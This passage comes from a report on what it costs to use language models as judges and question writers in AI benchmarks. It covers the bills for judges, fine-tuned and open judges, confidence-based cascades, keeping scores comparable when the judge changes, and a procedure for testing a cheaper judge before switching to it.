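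Frontier model prices have also fallen. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 4.1, which ran every stage of Bloom's published tests, has list prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. If those 19,200 transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens (an assumed figure) and each verdict took 1,000, marking them would cost $4,320 with Opus 4.1 and $2,304 with Fable 5.2.

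### Published bills

Published totals often combine the cost of marking with the cost of running the tested models, which can be much larger. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compared nine models on nine agent benchmarks, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which tests what 20 models know, reports spending about $705 on outside services. Its judge was a small Gemma model running on the team's own hardware, so hardly any of that sum went on marking.

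PaperBench separates the two costs. It asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and a judge marks them against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face gives these costs for an agent based on OpenAI's o1:

| Part of the bill | Per paper | All 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent (model charges) | $400 | $8,000 |
| Marking with o3-mini | $66 | $1,320 |
| Marking with o1 | about $830 | about $16,600 |

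Marking costs a sixth as much as running the agent when o3-mini is the judge, and twice as much when o1 is. So the assumption that marking accounts for most of the cost holds for long agent tasks only if the judge is expensive or has a lot to check.

Cost also affects how carefully researchers check a judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, ran each judge only once to save money, after three runs in early trials gave average results within 0.6% of each other. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for model judges, asks researchers to report the cost of marking, which would make such decisions easier to assess.

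### What the same work costs with people

The price of human marking is much less certain than the price of tokens. *The Hidden Ops Org Behind Your Evals* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, puts 600 high-quality labels at around $60,000, or $100 each. Those labels are for training models, and marking a test may well cost less. Reading time gives a rough alternative estimate. A 3,000-token prompt is about 2,250 words, so an expert might take ten minutes over a comparison, which would cost $8.33 at $50 an hour.

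People don't need to see every pair in both orders, so they would make 10,000 comparisons instead of 20,000. This would cost about $83,000 at the lower price and $1 million at the higher one, compared with $1,280 for Fable.

But the judge's verdicts still need correcting with gold labels, and a judge no more accurate than the models it marks can at most double the value of each label. Suppose Fable's sample efficiency factor is 1.5 and Haiku's is 1.3. (Both are invented.) Those factors assume an unlimited supply of verdicts. With only 500 questions, 200 human labels per model plus Fable's verdicts are about as precise as 250 labels alone. Haiku would need about 217. For 20 models at $8.33 a label, the bills are:

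| Judge | Human labels | Cost of labels | Cost of judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | $41,700 | – | $41,700 |
| Haiku 5.5 | about 4,350 | $36,200 | $16 | $36,200 |
| Fable 5.2 | 4,000 | $33,300 | $1,280 | $34,600 |

Fable has a higher price than Haiku but saves about 350 more labels, so it costs less overall if a label costs more than about $3.60. At $100 a label, it would save about $34,000 compared with Haiku. If the two judges were equally accurate, Haiku would be cheaper. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether the cheaper judge saves money without knowing how closely each judge's verdicts follow the human labels.

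Long transcripts make human labels far more expensive. A 200,000-token transcript is about 150,000 words, or ten hours of reading, which costs $500 at the same hourly rate. Labelling 200 transcripts for each of 20 agents would cost $2 million, while Fable could mark all 10,000 transcripts for $16,400. Few evaluators could afford the human labels, so most would have to label fewer transcripts, have people check only selected passages, or use tasks whose outcome a program can check.

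### When the judge's price matters

For a single comparison of 20 models, human labels cost so much more than the judge's verdicts that the judge's price hardly matters. It matters when marking is continuous, because an evaluator can label one sample, use it to correct the judge's verdicts, and then run the judge on millions of further answers. The same correction can be used at least until the models or their users change enough to make it out of date.

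The table assumes the same 3,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per verdict and no discounts. The workloads are invented. The training run has 1,000 steps, each with eight answers to each of 512 prompts, and uses the judge's scores as the reward.

| Use | Verdicts | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one model daily for a year (500 questions, both orders) | 365,000 | $292 | $23,400 |
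| One training run | 4.1 million | $3,300 | $262,000 |
| Monitoring 100,000 conversations a day for a year | 36.5 million | $29,200 | $2.3 million |

Batch processing would halve the cost of monitoring, but only if nobody needs the verdict in time to stop a conversation. Costs also multiply for developers who test a model repeatedly during training. Hugging Face cites a finding that evaluating every saved version of a small model can cost more than the model's initial training.

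Small laboratories and academic groups reach their budget limit much sooner. According to Hugging Face, one run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents, can cost $2,829, more than some graduate students' annual travel budget. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times to measure the agents' consistency would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. A cheaper judge would help these groups most on tests like PaperBench, where an expensive judge can double or triple the total cost, and least on tests where most of the cost comes from running the agents.

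## Can cheaper models take over, and what does the change involve?

Cheaper models can already do part of the judge's work as well as a frontier model. They do well when the evidence for a verdict is in the text, and badly when they have to work something out themselves, such as whether a program runs correctly. An evaluator can train a small model to judge, use one without further training, or have one mark the clear cases and send the rest to a frontier model.

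### Training a small judge

A fine-tuned judge is a smaller model with extra training in marking answers, often based on a larger model's verdicts. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three small open models in a typical way:

1. They chose questions with known answers: olympiad-style maths problems and the exam questions of MMLU-Pro.
2. Several models answered each question 20 times. The team paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style.
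3. GPT-4o, the teacher, compared the two answers several times and wrote an explanation and a verdict each time.
4. The team used the known answers to sort GPT-4o's verdicts into right and wrong ones.
5. The small model learned to imitate the right judgments, to prefer them to the wrong ones (a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO), or both.

Step 4 removes the teacher's mistakes, but it needs an answer key. Sycophancy and essay quality don't have one, so a developer who uses only the teacher's verdicts must accept even those that favour the teacher's own model family. The small judge may then inherit that preference, even if the judge and teacher come from different developers. The experiments on preference leakage showed that students pick up a teacher's style from its answers, and a preference for that style could plausibly spread in the same way. A test for bias should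 therefore include the teacher's family as well as the small judge's own.

### How long a trained judge lasts

Singh and colleagues then tested how well a judge trained on weaker models' answers marks stronger models' answers. The weaker models, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer whichever order the answers were presented in.

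On maths, every judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining the judges on those answers improved their accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points on the stronger models' answers and rose by 1.3 to 4.4 points after retraining.

The maths judges trained with DPO alone lost points because their training was outdated, not because stronger models' answers are harder to mark. Retraining gained more than these judges had lost, so the new judges marked the stronger models' answers better than the old ones had marked the weaker models' answers. Training by imitation alone worked less well, and retraining those judges gained two points at most.

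Full retraining isn't always necessary. After the team gave the DPO judges a shorter course of extra training on the stronger answers, Ministral 8B did as well as a fully retrained judge, while Mistral 24B was 0.7 points behind and Llama 3.1 8B 3.3 points behind.

New questions often reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons on maths, judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen, by up to 10.2 points. This is a problem for generated tests, because their main advantage is a constant supply of new questions.

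The release dates of the two groups overlap, so the study can't show how many months a trained judge remains usable. It suggests retesting the judge whenever clearly stronger models are added to the test.

### Open models without special training

Some open models judge well without further training. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 general-purpose judges. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about research papers and company reports, and put a flaw into one turn of one conversation in each pair. A judge got credit only if it identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

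The team gave ratings to both the judges and the conversation pairs. If a judge has rating *R* and a pair has rating *D*, the chance that the judge gets it right is

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *R*)/400)).

| Judge | Open weights | Rating, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 1959 ± 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 1867 ± 65 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 1713 ± 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 1706 ± 49 |
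| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 1695 ± 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 1631 ± 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 1510 ± 43 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 867 ± 42 |

Kimi and Gemma rank above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their leads over Opus are far larger than the margin of error, but Gemma's lead over GPT-5.4 is not. Gemma cost 0.23 cents per comparison, less than a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's price.

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still much better than Gemma. On a pair that Gemma has a 50% chance of getting right, the formula gives Gemini an 82% chance. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model like Gemma, has less than a 1% chance, so an evaluator can't assume that one cheap judge is good enough because another is.

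A newer version of a model can also be a worse judge. Opus 4.7 ranked below the older Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 also beat it in a follow-up test. Four rewritten prompts didn't close the gap. Tang and colleagues think Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason, often reasons too little before judging. A routine upgrade therefore needs the same checks as a switch to another developer's model.

The ratings depend on GPT-5.5 having inserted the flaws as instructed. The researchers read 120 of the pairs and found 17 ambiguous or faulty. They removed those, along with the 5% of pairs that judges found hardest. They also left out fine-tuned judges, so the ranking doesn't show how those would compare.

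### What a cheap judge can and can't mark

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that writes no text. JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, only returns a probability for each permitted verdict. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time.

| Task | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
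| Check an answer against supplied evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Compare a final answer with a reference | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Choose the correct answer to a hard question (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Choose the right answer when the wrong one is more elaborate | 76.6% | 90.1% |

The team distinguishes between verdicts a judge can read directly in the text and verdicts it has to derive. On code with a visible bug, both judges were right at least 99% of the time. JEV was 21 points behind the other judge on competition programming problems, where the judge has to trace what the code does, and 28 points behind on logic puzzles.

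Paying more for a judge didn't always help. When the judges had to decide, without reference material, whether a general response contained invented facts, JEV was right 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 56.0%. Both were close to guessing, though their stated confidence averaged more than 90%. Changing the judge won't fix this, because the task needs reference material or people to check the facts.

Cheap judges do better with rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV and Perplexity's Decider with human labels for 5,003 verdicts on single criteria. The Decider is the open model Qwen3.8 27B, fine-tuned to make such decisions. Three small general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost at least 16 times as much as either. Yet JEV was significantly less accurate than these models in only four of 27 comparisons, and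 the Decider in five.

The Decider, which was trained as a judge, matched human grades more often than the general-purpose models on learners' essays but less often on whole dialogues. On essays, it gave exactly the human grade 47% of the time, compared with 14% to 30% for the general-purpose models. On dialogues, it did so 41% of the time, compared with 47% to 57% for the other models.

### Letting the cheap judge pass on hard cases

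In a *cascade*, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to do this with a guarantee. If α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, they choose a confidence threshold λ such that

P(verdict agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The method sets the threshold using a sample with human labels, so an unlucky sample could produce a bad threshold. A second number, δ, caps the chance of this. The method starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, it counts the disagreements among the accepted verdicts and works out how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be.

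Suppose α is 15% and δ is 10%. At one threshold, the judge accepts 300 of the labelled cases and disagrees with people on 30 of them, or 10%. The upper limit on that rate is about 12.6%, which is below 15%, so the threshold is safe. At a looser threshold, the judge accepts 400 cases and disagrees on 54, or 13.5%. That rate is still under 15%, but its upper limit is about 16%, so the method keeps the stricter threshold.

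The confidence a judge reports is usually too high. Jung and colleagues instead estimated confidence by running each judge several times, with different examples of human preferences in the prompt, and averaging the probabilities. Confidence was low when the runs disagreed.

One study tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, using 500 human labels to set the thresholds. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 78% of comparisons.

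| Target agreement | Comparisons the cascade decided | Share of those decided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.1% | 11.9% |
| 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% |

The cascade met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with a δ of 10%. It cost about a third less than having GPT-4 mark everything when each judge ran once, but with five runs, as in the table, it cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 verdict per comparison.

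At the 85% target, the cascade also leaves 37% of cases undecided. People tend to disagree on these cases too. Dropping them may change the ranking if some models produce more of them than others. The guarantee is an average over all accepted verdicts, so a cascade could meet its target and still be unfair to one model family.

Jung and colleagues also set the thresholds on some models' answers and tested them on other models' answers, and the guarantee still held. This is encouraging, but both sets of answers came from the same dataset. It is a milder test than using answers from a new generation of stronger models, which Singh and colleagues found harder for trained judges.

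Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend the guarantee to choosing the best of up to 20 answers. Confidence is a poor guide with so many options, so their method first draws up a shortlist that has at least a 1 − α chance of containing the answer people prefer. It then picks from the shortlist only when the judge is confident, with an error rate of at most ε. The final choice agrees with people at least (1 − ε)(1 − α) of the time, or 85.5% if α is 5% and ε is 10%. This also assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred answer less often when confidence is higher.

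### A cascade that decides everything

Li, Miao and colleagues used a simpler cascade that leaves no case undecided, aiming to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy for less money. JEV judges each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 decides whenever JEV's average confidence is below the threshold. JEV costs so little that the cascade's cost, as a fraction of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, is roughly the share of pairs sent to GPT-6.

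| Pairs tested | Cascade accuracy | GPT-6 alone | Passed to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Exam, maths, code and instruction tasks | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The bottom two rows come from a live test on new data, following a plan the team fixed in advance. The cascade kept GPT-6's accuracy but saved little where JEV was weak. The small lead on RewardBench may partly reflect faulty labels. A reviewer examined 29 disputed verdicts there without knowing which judge had given them, and found GPT-6 right in 17 and JEV right in five.

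A cheap first judge has to be less confident when it is wrong, so that it passes those pairs on to the stronger model. GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3 Flash were too often confident and wrong, and cascades that started with them lost 7.4 and 4.4 points on JudgeBench. The cascade that started with GPT-4.1 mini stayed within a point of GPT-6, but only because it passed on 92% of the pairs, which saved almost no money.

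Choosing the threshold requires labels from the test it will be used on. When the team picked the cheapest threshold that looked no more than two points worse than GPT-6 on the labelled sample, the cascade lost more than two points on other data 40% to 50% of the time. Requiring the lower confidence limit to stay within two points of GPT-6 cut this to about 5% with 96 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%.

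Rao and Callison-Burch are less optimistic about accuracy. On the cases where JEV was most confidently wrong, the general-purpose models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. A cascade that started with JEV and passed cases to these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight.

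The tasks probably explain the difference. On JudgeBench, a stronger model can work out the correct answer, and GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. Rubric grades are often a matter of degree, and judges of all sizes differ from human graders in similar ways, so passing an essay to a more expensive judge may produce the same wrong grade.

### Cheaper question generators

There is less evidence on using cheaper models to write the questions, and less money to save, because writing them is usually a small part of the total cost. Source documents help because the model doesn't have to supply the facts. In YourBench, which provides documents, the open models Qwen2.5 32B and DeepSeek V3 wrote mostly valid questions. In BenchMaker, GPT-4o mini also did fairly well with only a description to work from.

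Source documents don't prevent every failure. phi-4, for example, still added irrelevant material to its questions. The clearest failure was in languages with little available text, where the open models Xu and colleagues tested couldn't write good enough test material. Those models wrote from instructions about topic, length and style, so the study doesn't show whether a source document in the language would have helped.

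If experts check every question, the cost per usable question is

(cost of writing + cost of checking) / share that passes.

If checking a question costs $20, as estimated earlier, GPT-4o mini's half-cent questions, with 7.5% rejected, cost $21.63 per accepted question. FLAME's 28-cent questions, mostly from Gemini 3.1 Pro and with 1.5% rejected, cost $20.59. The questions covered different subjects, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models, but it shows how easily the cost of checking rejected questions can cancel the saving from a cheaper model. If nobody checks the questions, the cheaper model costs far less but leaves more errors in the test.

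More complicated material is hard to write even for frontier models. In RankJudge, automatic checks rejected 379 of GPT-5.5's 1,200 conversation pairs. When the model had to make an answer disorganised without making it wrong, only 34 of 174 pairs passed. A cheap writer with a strong checker might still work, because the checker is told which flaw to look for, which makes its task easier than the judge's. But checking the rejected pairs costs money too.

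Bloom's generator also plays the user, and the choice of model for that role can change the results considerably. A cheaper model therefore needs testing in that role too, on models with known quirks.

### Why old and new scores don't match

A score from a new judge isn't comparable with one from the old judge, even if both judges are equally accurate. In ReFigBench, replacing GPT-5.4 with a Qwen judge raised every average score but barely changed the ranking. Comparing a new model's Qwen score with an older model's GPT-5.4 score would therefore have overstated the new model's improvement.

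The best solution is to keep every tested model's answers and have the new judge mark them again. At the prices in the last section, Claude Haiku 5.5 could repeat 20,000 comparisons for $16. Producing the answers again could cost far more, particularly for agents, and may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

If marking everything again is too expensive, both judges can mark a shared sample. Suppose model A scored 78% under the old judge and model B scores 75% under the new one. On a sample of 400 of A's stored answers, the new judge rejects 40 that the old judge accepted and accepts 8 that it rejected. This is a net loss of 32 answers, or 8 points. A would therefore score about 70% under the new judge, which puts B ahead by about 5 points.

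That 8-point adjustment has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which adds to the uncertainty in B's lead. It also applies only to model A. A judge may be stricter towards one model family than another, so each family needs its own sample.

In Singh and colleagues' maths experiments, judges trained on stronger models' answers were about as accurate on weaker models' answers as the judges they replaced, with differences ranging from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher. This suggests that a retrained judge can take over without much loss of accuracy. The old and new judges' scores may still not be interchangeable, because equally accurate judges can make different mistakes.

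Changing the generator is harder to correct for, because the old answers were written for the old questions, so some of the same models have to take both tests. Tang and colleagues did this when they replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as RankJudge's generator. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh as a judge, and Opus rose from 11th to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.979). The new set had only 107 informative pairs, so the exact places are uncertain, but both models did better on the material they had generated. When a benchmark changes its generator, the old and new generators are therefore likely to move most in the ranking.

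### A replacement test

An evaluator can test a cheaper judge before switching to it. The numbers below are examples, and the right ones depend on how large an error the evaluator can accept.

1. *Collect gold labels.* Choose stored answers from every model family, including the strongest recent models, and have people or a program mark them. Use the same format as the real test. In RankJudge, the order of the judges when they scored conversations one at a time had a correlation of only 0.81 with their order when they compared pairs. Fit the new judge's instructions on separate answers, since the old instructions may suit only the old judge, as Bloom's comparison of judges suggested.

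2. *Compare both judges with the labels.* Calculate each judge's kappa, then check whether the difference in accuracy is small enough. Suppose that on 400 answers only the old judge is right on 24 and only the new judge on 16. The new judge is 2 points less accurate, with a 90% interval from 4.6 points worse to 0.6 better. If a loss of 5 points is acceptable, it passes. With 100 answers and the same rates, the interval would reach 7.2 points worse, and the test would be inconclusive. This happens often. Of JEV's 27 comparisons in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, 11 showed neither a significant difference nor a gap reliably under 5 points.

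3. *Check each family for bias.* For each family, subtract the human pass rate from the judge's. If the judge is 2 points too lenient towards most families but 7 towards one, the extra 5 may be favouritism. Include the families of the small judge and its teacher. If the judge is wrong on 14% of answers, 200 labels per family give a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a small bias will go unnoticed.

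4. *Check the ranking.* Have the new judge mark all the stored answers and compare the order of the models. A high rank correlation isn't enough if the model in first place changes. Where two models swap, use the human labels to find out which judge was right.

5. *Set a date for the next test.* Repeat the test when stronger models arrive, when the questions change in kind, or when a developer updates the judge. Include some fresh labels each time. An open model that the evaluator runs itself won't change without notice, and Li, Miao and colleagues found that the best open models of JEV's type now match its accuracy.

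The test needs 200 labels for each of four families, or 800 in total, which would cost about $6,700 at the earlier estimate of $8.33 per label. Replacing Claude Fable 5.2 with Haiku on a single set of 20,000 comparisons saves only $1,264, so the test would cost about five times as much as the replacement saves. The test makes sense if the judge will be used daily or to score a training run, or if the evaluator already needs the labels to correct the judge's scores.

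### Will falling prices settle the matter?

Cheap judges are improving quickly. JEV scores 78.6% on JudgeBench, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that costs 44 times as much. An evaluator who was satisfied with GPT-4.1's verdicts could now get better ones for much less money.

But the tested models are improving too, and as they improve, a given judge tends to save fewer human labels. If a judge is wrong on 10% of answers and a model fails on only 5%, most of the failures it flags may be its own errors. Evaluators usually most want to test the newest models, and JEV is 14.5 points behind GPT-6 Astra on JudgeBench.

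As frontier judges get cheaper, replacing them saves less money. If the prices of the frontier judge and its cheaper replacement both halve, the ratio between them stays the same but the saving in dollars halves, while the human labels needed to test the replacement cost as much as before.

Whether a cheaper model can take over the marking probably depends on whether the marking gets harder as the tested models improve. Comparing a final answer with a reference stays about as hard however capable the tested model is, so a cheap judge that does this well today should remain good enough. Finding the error in a long proof or an agent's record gets harder as errors become rarer and subtler. For that work, a cheap judge would have to improve faster than the models it marks, and a lower price per token doesn't make that more likely.
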